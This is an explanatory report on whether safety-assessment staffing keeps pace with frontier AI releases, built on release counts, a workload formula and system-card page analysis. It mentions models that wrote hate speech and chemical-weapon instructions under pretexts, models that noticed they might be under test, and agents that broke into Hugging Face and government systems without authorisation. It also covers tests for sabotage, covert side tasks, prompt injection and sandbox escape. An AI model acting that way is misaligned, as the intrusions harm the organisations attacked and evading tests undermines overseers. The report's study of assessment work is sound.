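# How Much Safety Assessment Work New AI Models Create, and Whether Staffing Keeps Up

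## What a safety assessment involves and how to measure the work

A safety assessment is the testing, analysis, writing and sign-off by which a developer decides whether and how to release an AI model or a product built on it. Frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability when released, get the heaviest assessments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the best-known ones. Assessors want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it misbehaves unprompted, for instance by deceiving its users, and how easily its safeguards can be bypassed. The public learns about this work mostly from system cards (some developers call them model cards), the documents in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards. For a later update, variant or product, a developer may publish an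 addendum, a shorter document that extends the earlier card.

Every new frontier model needs a safety assessment, and only specialists can do the work. It is hard to tell whether companies and governments hire them as fast as the work grows, because no laboratory is known to publish how many hours its assessments take. Any comparison has to rely on indirect signs, and knowing what happens between training a model and releasing it helps in interpreting them.

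Much of a safety assessment consists of evaluations, which are defined tests, with a scoring rule, of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations run without supervision. A program sets the task, the model works on it, and another program or model marks the result. Red teaming is less scripted. People or AI systems try to defeat a model's safeguards or make it behave harmfully.

### The release of Claude Opus 4.6

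Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Newer models have long overtaken it, but its *System Card* (2026) describes the steps that led to release and names the teams involved. The process followed Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The May 2025 version of the policy divided the work into a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive assessment and a capability decision. Opus 4.6 scored high enough to need the comprehensive assessment. In the capability decision, Anthropic had to judge whether the safeguards and security measures of "AI Safety Level" 3 were sufficient or whether the model had become dangerous enough to need those of level 4.

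Anthropic began testing before training ended, using several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved during training. Some had gone through safety training. Others were "helpful-only" snapshots, which have no safeguards. Assessors need these because they can't tell how much a model knows about viruses if it refuses to answer questions about them. Anthropic also tested the final release candidate. Different snapshots were strongest in different fields, so to be cautious, Anthropic counted a score no matter which snapshot achieved it. This approach multiplies the number of runs, because each test is run repeatedly on each snapshot. Anthropic repeated each of its tests of AI research ability 30 times and allowed the model 30 attempts at its hacking challenges.

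Nearly all of that is machine time, so another run uses computing power but very little staff time. Staff study failures, revise prompts in response, and check odd results. One set of computational biology tasks was scored automatically, but specialists from Anthropic and its contractor Faculty.ai still analysed the transcripts by hand.

The search for misbehaviour also combined automated testing with human review. A helpful-only version of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the investigator. It started from about 770 written instructions, ran each three times and scored the roughly 2,400 resulting conversations. In a separate, open-ended audit, twenty AI agents at a time looked for problems, pooled their findings and then searched in new directions, for about fifty rounds. Staff then read the transcripts with the worst scores. This reading produced some of the more telling findings,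 including that Opus 4.6 would often write hate-speech posts if told that they were training data for a hate-speech filter.

Biology took more of the visible expert time than any other area. Anthropic recruited twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology, gave some of them the model and the rest only the internet, and allowed each up to 20 hours over three days to write a report on a novel biological workflow. This is called an uplift trial because it measures how much better people do with the model than without it. The participants could have spent 400 hours in total. Several expert graders then read every report, but Anthropic does not say how long that took. In another trial, PhD-level experts had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. More than a dozen specialists also red-teamed the model on biological weapons.

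Because adding staff cannot shorten a three-day trial, Anthropic ran the uplift trials and the biological red teaming on an earlier, helpful-only snapshot, and relied on automated scores to argue that the released model was no more dangerous. The length of the trials also varies between releases. Participants in the virus trial had two days with Claude Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6, so counting one uplift trial per model would miss the change in hours.

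Three internal teams compiled the evidence on catastrophic risks into a report. They were Bio, Cyber and a new team named Takeoff Intel, which apparently covers the risk of AI systems carrying out AI research on their own. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report. This work also takes expert time, but it is less visible in a card than test scores are, because a week spent finding a flaw in an argument may change only one sentence.

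Outsiders worked alongside. Testing before release, by the developer or by others with early access, goes by the name of pre-deployment testing, and the time between assessors' first access and the release decision is the testing window. For Opus 4.6 the windows were short:

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, spent three working days testing whether an early snapshot would sabotage safety research.
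- The US government's testing centre, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had one-week windows for biology and for hacking, where it set the model hundreds of challenges.
- Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, received one snapshot on 24 January and another on 26 January. The model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial new experiments. Those would have taken a significant amount of time, and Apollo gave no formal assessment.

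Anthropic was already correcting the published card on 6 February, so Apollo's window was under two weeks. Anthropic does not publish the results of some outside work, such as the US National Nuclear Security Administration's assessments of Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks.

The remaining work was judgement. Anthropic consulted external experts on the final results, Takeoff Intel issued a final report, and the stress-testing team commented once more. Then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decided that level 3 was enough. For autonomous AI research, most of the automated tests were saturated, meaning that the model scored too high for them to rule out a risk, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of sixteen technical employees. It asked them whether the model, with three months of better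 tooling, could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two believed that the model already could. Anthropic went back to the last five, found that each had pictured an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and recorded a result of zero out of sixteen. Nobody seems to have asked the other eleven to reconsider. The survey and follow-up can hardly have taken many hours, yet the decision rested on them more than on thousands of automated runs, so hours measure the amount of work but are a poor guide to which parts matter.

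### How the process varies

Anthropic changed its procedure within weeks, on 24 February 2026 according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the new policy. The company now splits the work between two kinds of document. A system card still accompanies each major release, and in a separate risk report the company argues how much risk all its models pose as a group. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months, approved by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also requires extra analyses between reports, for example within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed in public.

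Assessment now also starts earlier. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before letting staff widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. By August, reviews before internal deployment had become regular enough that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devoted a section to them. A count of public releases leaves out this work when a model stays inside the company.

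The work in a safety assessment can shrink as well as grow. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials and other laborious investigations for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would probably not change the risk assessment. This seems a sensible use of scarce experts, but it also means that no single number of hours can represent every assessment.

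OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several jobs that outside assessors do for the company, which makes ChatGPT. Independent laboratories run their own tests on early snapshots of a model, in some fields both with and without safeguards. Subject experts try out realistic scenarios and rate the model's help in surveys. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming because the aim is to gauge capability, not to break a particular safeguard. Sometimes outsiders check only the method. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside organisations could have afforded to repeat the experiment, so assessors spent several weeks reviewing it instead, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response.

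Spending cannot replace hours as a measure of work in these arrangements, because some assessors are unpaid. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, but some decline. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, so a budget would not show that work. It recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model came out on 9 November.

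### Workload per assessor

The quantity of interest is the number of assessment hours required in a period, divided by the full-time-equivalent staff available to do them:

**Workload per assessor = R × V × h × (1 − a) / N**

| Letter | Meaning | Public evidence that stands in for it |
|---|---|---|
| R | Model releases in the period | Dated announcements and system cards |
| V | Reviews per model, counting the first | Addenda, product launches and updates with tests of their own |
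| h | Hours per review, at the level of automation at the start of the period | Numbers of tests and trial participants, length of system cards, days reported by outside testers |
| a | Share of those hours that AI has since taken over | Developers' accounts of using models in testing, staff surveys, experiments on similar tasks |
| N | Full-time-equivalent staff | Team pages, job advertisements, government headcounts |

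The result is in hours per person. If it exceeds what one person can work in the period, the release is delayed, staff work longer hours, or some of the testing is not done.

Calculating R and V requires a rule for what counts as one model. The September card covers two products with identical weights, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another such pair. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for approved organisations. It makes sense to treat each pair as one release with more than one thing to review, since the two products share the same capabilities but have different safeguards.

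V also rises with the number of deployment surfaces, meaning the ways a model reaches users or acts in the world, such as a chat app, a coding agent, a browser agent or a fine-tuning service. A good result on one surface does not carry over to the next. When Anthropic's automated investigator gave Opus 4.6 a simulated desktop computer, the model wrote instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet, a type of lapse that was absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Nor does a good result carry over to a fine-tuned version of the model, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour and weaken its safeguards. Risk reports fit the formula less well because they are written on a schedule, so the work they add does not grow in step with releases.

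It is not always clear who counts toward N. The twenty biologists were not Anthropic's assessors, and the sixteen employees in the survey had other jobs. If h includes such people's hours, N has to include a matching fraction of them. The current policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" but does not specify a number of staff.

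The least visible factors are h and a, and they are hard to tell apart. Suppose a developer adds a test that an AI system runs and marks from start to finish. One analyst counts the hours a person would have needed, which raises h, and credits AI with all of them, which raises a. Another analyst leaves the test out. Both get the same h × (1 − a), the human hours left in a review. Nobody would ever have held those 2,400 investigative conversations by hand, so counting them as labour saved would inflate both h and a without changing the human hours left. An estimate of h is usable only with an estimate of a that counts the same tasks.

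It is also hard to estimate h from system cards, because h is the hours a review requires and the cards record what assessors did. Anthropic left out three of the forty challenges in a public hacking benchmark because of "infrastructural and timing constraints", and the card doesn't show how much work Apollo's missing experiments would have taken. If assessors were falling behind, the published record would tend to understate the work they should have done.

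Because the factors multiply, modest growth in each can produce a large increase in work. In a hypothetical case where releases double, reviews per model rise by half, and each review takes a third longer, the workload quadruples (2 × 1.5 × 1.33 ≈ 4). That is growth of 300 per cent, whereas adding the percentages would give about 183 per cent. A workforce that doubled over the same period would still face twice as much work per person. Automation reduces the work left for people. If a is the share of hours that AI has taken over, raising a from zero to 50 per cent halves the remaining work, and so does raising it from 90 to 95 per cent. An error of five percentage points in a therefore matters little while AI does little of the work, but can change the answer by a factor of two once AI does most of it.

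## Counting model releases

The number of releases, R in the workload formula, depends heavily on what counts as a release, although it looks like the easiest factor to measure because companies announce their models publicly. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) lists 13 major releases from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI and 8 from Google between the start of 2023 and June 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) lists 27, 63 and 26, respectively. OpenAI has fewer releases than Anthropic in the first count but more than twice as many in the second.

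Some of the difference comes from the period covered. Keenable's list begins in 2018, when OpenAI was already publishing language models and Anthropic did not exist. Some also comes from how variants are treated. SwiftAlerts leaves out "point releases and minor checkpoints", although its examples of major releases include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose names suggest point releases. Keenable's list covers far more of the models released by ten companies. However, an AI tool compiled the list and Keenable does not review such output, so it is more useful for finding releases to check than for counting them.

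### A rule for counting

A good rule for measuring workload is to count each time a developer has something new to assess. Models launched together can share much of an assessment, as with the Fable and Mythos pairs. So can models that differ more, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic covered in one system card. A small model launched on its own needs a separate assessment, though often a lighter one. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports using only automated tests to assess Claude Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological risks.

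The table below therefore counts launch days, which are days when a company released at least one model under a new name in its main series (Claude, GPT and OpenAI's o-series, or Gemini). It leaves out models with downloadable weights, dated updates that keep an existing name, and OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which let a model compute for longer.

Most of the dates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Epoch dates some models by a version label instead of the launch, so the table uses the launch dates for Claude 3 and Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) and o1 (5 December 2024). The average gap is the time from the first launch in a period to the last, divided by the number of intervals between launches, so small errors in the dates of the other launches do not affect it. The last column counts the launches that included a model that scored above all the company's earlier ones on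 Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Company and period | Launches | Number | Average gap (days) | New company highs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet (4 Mar), Claude 3 Haiku (13 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun), Claude 3.5 Haiku with an updated 3.5 Sonnet (22 Oct) | 4 | 77 | 3 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Haiku 4.5 (15 Oct), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | 6 | 55 | 5 |
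| Anthropic, January to July 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Sonnet 5 (30 Jun), Opus 5 (24 Jul) | 7 | 28 | 4 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), GPT-4o mini (18 Jul), o1-preview and o1-mini (12 Sep), o1 (5 Dec) | 4 | 69 | 3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o3-mini (31 Jan), GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), GPT-4.1 family (14 Apr), o3 and o4-mini (16 Apr), GPT-5 family (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | 7 | 52 | 3 |
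| OpenAI, January to July 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.5 Instant (5 May), GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (9 Jul) | 6 | 31 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (14 May), 1.5 Flash (23 May), 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) | 3 | 106 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 2.0 Flash Thinking (21 Jan), 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (31 Mar), 2.5 Flash (17 Apr), 3 Pro (18 Nov), 3 Flash (17 Dec) | 6 | 66 | 3 |
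| Google DeepMind, January to July 2026 | 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.1 Flash-Lite (3 Mar), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (21 Jul) | 4 | 51 | 1 |

If the January to July pace continued, Anthropic would launch models about twelve times in 2026, OpenAI ten times and Google seven. That would be three times Anthropic's 2024 figure and two and a half times OpenAI's.

Launches that raised a company's own best score have grown more slowly than launches overall. The three companies together had 8 in 2024, 11 in 2025 and 9 in the first seven months of 2026, a rate of about 15 a year. That is nearly double the 2024 figure, while all launches have grown about 2.7 times. Models that set a new high are the most likely to need a full assessment, so the total number of launches probably overstates how fast the heaviest work has grown. But some of the gains are tiny. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.3 Codex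 by about a quarter of a point, well within Epoch's margin of error.

Google's figures are the least certain because it often offers a preview long before the full launch. It previewed Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and counting from then would lengthen that year's average gap from 106 days to 150. Phased launches also make release dates uncertain at other companies. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but only to businesses at first, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported. The first date of outside access is usually the better choice for counting assessments, because by then the developer must have decided that the model is safe enough for those users.

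Anthropic kept releasing models at the same pace after July. In September it launched Fable 5.1 together with Mythos 5.1, and also launched Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 5.5 followed in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched together on 9 November. That makes at least twelve launches in 2026, unless some of the September models counted separately came out on the same day. The total excludes Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use but which Anthropic still had to assess.

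### Checking the published estimate

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Segreto calls this a clean halving each year. Segreto's counting rule is close to the one used above, since it also counts a family of models launched on the same day as one release.

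The dates reproduce most of these numbers, but Segreto seems to have applied the rule unevenly. Anthropic's 116 days for 2024 matches three launches, leaving out Claude 3 Haiku, while the 55 days for 2025 matches six launches, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Counting Haiku in both years gives a fall from 77 days to 55, and leaving it out of both gives a fall from 116 to 68, neither of which is a halving. The dates do support the 29 days for 2026 and the halving between 2025 and 2026.

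OpenAI's figures have the same problem. The 103-day gap for 2024 matches a count of GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 that leaves out GPT-4o mini, whereas the 52-day gap for 2025 includes the similarly small o3-mini. Adding GPT-4o mini reduces the 2024 gap to 69 days. Epoch's dates do not reproduce the 35-day gap for 2026. They give 31 days if the smaller models and GPT-5.5 Instant are included, and 51 days with only GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

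There are so few launches a year that including or excluding one small model can reverse a trend. Segreto found that Google's gap between launches widened in 2026, but in the table it narrows from 66 days to 51. Without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it would widen to 76. The evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI release models more often than in 2024 is therefore strong, but these data don't establish a precise rate of acceleration, and for Google even the direction since 2025 is unclear.

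### Why the industry-wide rate misleads

Headlines about release rates usually describe the whole industry. Across seven companies, Segreto counted 8 major releases in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average gap between releases shrank from 38 days to 8. But no company's assessment team faces a new model every eight days, because each team assesses only its own company's models before release.

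The average gap between releases across all companies shrinks whenever another company starts releasing models. Suppose one company launches a model every 35 days. If six more companies start launching at the same pace, the industry averages a launch every five days, but the first company's assessors have the same amount of work as before. Segreto attributes much of the industry-wide acceleration to this effect. The gap also depends on which companies are counted, and including Alibaba, Mistral, Z.AI and MiniMax shortens it further.

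The industry-wide count matters to organisations that test models from several developers, such as UK AISI, CAISI and METR. But they choose which models to test, so the count is closer to an upper limit on their work than a measure of it.

### When the law requires a new report

Legal rules offer another way to count releases, since they specify when a developer must publish or file something new. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

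SB 53 does not define a substantial modification. Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. Each company therefore sets its own threshold for when it must write a report, and two companies could make the same change to a model and reach different conclusions. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's approach and has the same trigger.

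The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a model report before they place a model with "systemic risk" on the market. The EU's AI Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signatories must also update the report when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have made it more capable. They must generally update the report for their most capable model at least every six months.

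The Code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already fully assessed. Roughly, this means that the developer foresees no materially different risk scenarios, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference in its design or safeguards is likely to increase the risk. The developer then doesn't need the independent outside evaluators that the Code otherwise requires. A cheaper version of a frontier model might qualify. A model that sets a new high score for its company would fail the benchmark condition if the gain were in a relevant field.

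European rules also count models differently from how companies market them. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, everything a developer makes from one large pretraining run counts as the same model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. So several products with different version numbers could be one model with an updated report. Outsiders usually cannot tell, because companies seldom disclose which releases share a pretraining run.

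Counting legal reports would therefore give a different R in California and in Europe, and the count would depend partly on developers' judgement. Launch days are a cruder basis for estimating workload but are easier to check.

### Models that never reach the public

Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger a transparency report. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

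OpenAI's policy can trigger work well before a launch. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI ran more evaluations and confirmed the rating on 1 September, two days before launch. A count of releases puts Astra in September, although much of the work took place in August.

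Some models are assessed but not released, at least for a while. At the end of September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A count of releases would leave out the assessment work that found this problem.

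No company publishes how many models it assesses for internal use or decides not to release. An R based on public launches is therefore a lower bound on the number of models assessed, and the undercount is probably growing as companies apply more of their safety rules during development. Counting public launches also misses most variants and addenda, which the formula counts under V. Of eight recent documents listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, some cover image generation, voice or specialised products, and several are addenda or updates to earlier cards.

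### Pauses and delays in 2026

The acceleration since 2024 may not continue. Segreto extrapolates Anthropic's trend to a launch every day by about 2031 but doubts the projection, because part of the increase came when companies stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began releasing them in smaller steps, a change they can make only once. Keenable's count offers some support for this doubt. Releases from its ten companies rose from 21 in 2023 to 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, but at the pace of the first seven months, 2026 would end with only about 94. The average time between new leaders on one benchmark index fell to 16 days at the end of 2025 but had risen to 28 by July 2026.

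Then the companies began to deliberately slow some of their own work. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

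Anthropic also had incidents, and it paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, Nolan (2026) reported at the start of September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that product teams stopped developing new features for a time, and that staff moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs.

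OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models in September, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had restarted, now without internet access. The pause seems to have been short. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that it lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, but Radar Digital is a minor outlet and the only source for the length.

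These interruptions are hard to see in the launch dates. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two weeks after announcing its August pause, and Anthropic launched three times in September. Models near completion can still come out while their successors' training is paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that a new model was still due soon but that the pause would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report from the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

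On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic could extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

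At its 2026 pace, Anthropic makes one and a half launches in six weeks. But the delay does not affect models already on sale, and any effect on launches will come in 2027. Amodei also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. The pause could reduce public launches sooner, but as worded, it still allows smaller models and releases to approved organisations, both of which need assessments.

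Fewer launches do not necessarily mean less work for assessors. During its August slowdown, OpenAI ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how its models behaved, and began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. Some evaluations of Astra also had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. In the formula, a pause can lower R while raising h, the hours each review takes.

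## Measuring what one assessment contains

There is less public evidence about the hours each review takes, h in the workload formula, than about launches. The best evidence comes from system cards, and their length is the easiest thing to measure. Anthropic's cards are the most useful for this because the company describes its tests in more detail than its competitors do.

### How long the cards are

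| Model | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (addendum) | June 2024 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | about 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | about 147 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 153 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 244 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | about 230 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 246 |
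| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 193 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 210 |

The page counts for Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.8 and 5 and for Fable 5.1 are the last page numbers in Anthropic's tables of contents, so those documents may be slightly longer. *Overview*, an online guide to the Mythos Preview card, gives the card's length as 244 pages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives 319 pages for the June card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

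The June 2026 card was forty times as long as the 2024 addendum, but that comparison exaggerates the growth. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* only updated the Claude 3 model card, and the company had already put its catastrophic-risk tests of Claude 3 Opus in a separate report. The Claude 4 card of May 2025 is a fairer starting point, and the June 2026 card, thirteen months later, was about 2.7 times as long.

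The Opus 5 card, published six weeks after the Fable 5 card, was 40 per cent shorter. Opus 5 was the less capable model, which reduces the assessment work. Anthropic (2026) explains in the Fable 5 card that its conclusions about Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on automated AI research had rested on "a bound inherited from a more capable prior model", Mythos Preview. If the stronger model was below the danger threshold, the weaker ones must be too. Mythos 5 was stronger than any earlier model, so Anthropic had to assess it directly.

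That cannot be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 also had a stronger predecessor, and its card was 53 pages longer than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were Anthropic's most capable models when they came out, yet their card was a third shorter than the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. Some of the drop must come from decisions about what to publish.

Even with shorter cards, the total volume is large. The five cards in the table from April to July 2026 add up to more than 1,200 pages, and Anthropic published another for Claude Sonnet 5 in the same period. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came out only twelve days apart.

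OpenAI's and Google's cards are much shorter than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" by comparison. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, from a few months earlier, contrasts Anthropic's 150 pages with Google's brief overview of the tests on Gemini 3 Pro. Google's overview often mentioned a test without giving the result, and Anthropic sometimes did the same. A test takes as much work whether or not the company publishes the result, so differences in page counts between companies reflect openness more than effort.

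### What the cards cover

In June 2024, Anthropic's safety teams tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for catastrophic risks in three areas. They tested its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and measured how much it helped non-experts. They gave it hacking challenges. They also checked whether it could write code that passed a set of automatic tests, as an early sign of whether it could work on its own. The addendum's safety section takes up one page. Elsewhere, the addendum reports that Anthropic used two public datasets to check that the model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones.

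The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still covers weapons, hacking and autonomy, but Anthropic now tests far more than that:

- **Harmful requests.** The tests cover long conversations as well as single questions, with separate sets for child safety, self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and elections.
- **Agents.** Anthropic tests whether the model will help with malicious coding or run a covert influence campaign. It also tests whether attackers can hijack the model by hiding instructions in the material it reads, known as prompt injection, and does so separately for coding, computer use and browsing.
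- **Alignment.** Staff monitor the model's use inside the company, review its training data and test its honesty. They also measure whether it could carry out a forbidden side task without being caught.
- **Model welfare.** Anthropic interviews the model about its circumstances and measures its preferences, in case it has interests that matter morally.

Incidents probably also add to the list. Anthropic's automated audit in September had a new section on hacking targets outside the assigned task, after the summer's disclosures about models misbehaving in cybersecurity tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the November card section by section. The card covers escapes from sandboxes (closed environments for testing models) and a test of whether the model would publish harmful content to public software libraries.

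Alignment takes up more space than any other safety subject. It filled 65 of about 147 pages in the card for Sonnet 4.5. The next table shows how Anthropic divided five later cards.

| Pages on | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks, including hacking | 35 | 38 | 42 | 39 | 45 |
| Harmful requests, wellbeing and bias | 17 | 34 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
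| Agents | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Alignment | 49 | 68 | 73 | 41 | 49 |
| **All safety sections** | **111** | **150** | **144** | **107** | **125** |
| Model welfare | 4 | 8 | 37 | 29 | 27 |
| General capabilities | 22 | 30 | 44 | 43 | 40 |
| Summary, contents, introduction, appendices | 16 | 24 | 21 | 14 | 18 |

The second row includes honesty tests for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic later moved to the alignment section.

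Between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.1, the cards grew by 57 pages, but the safety sections grew by only 14. Most of the rest of the growth came from the sections on model welfare and general capabilities. The Opus 5 card has fewer safety pages than the Opus 4.5 card, though it is 40 pages longer overall. Only the pages on catastrophic risks have grown fairly steadily, by about a quarter in nine months.

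### What page counts miss

Some of the growth comes from material that Anthropic used to publish elsewhere. The five cards before Opus 4.5 had no section on general capabilities, because Anthropic reported those results in launch announcements. Moving them into the Opus 4.5 card added 22 pages but not necessarily any new tests. Without that section, the card would have been 131 pages, shorter than the Sonnet 4.5 card.

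Anthropic also reuses text. The card for Opus 4.6 "largely retained the descriptions" of tests that Anthropic had already run on Opus 4.5. By November, Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the new card's account of training and earlier versions. AI help also reduces the work of producing each page. Staff used Opus 4.6 to analyse results and repair the software that tested it, and the more recent cards include Claude's own review of the alignment assessment.

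Page counts can also understate the work, which is the more serious error because the most laborious work can take up very little space. In the Fable 5.1 card, biological and chemical tests involving human participants fill two pages, while automated tests of biological risk fill eleven. The single page on the safety of Claude 3.5 Sonnet covers newly designed tests in three fields, pre-release testing by the UK AI Safety Institute, and an initial assessment by METR.

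Some assessment work is published outside the card. A few days after the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic published a separate report on whether the model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has more than sixty pages on misalignment alone. When a card is short because it refers readers to a report like this, the work was still done but is documented there.

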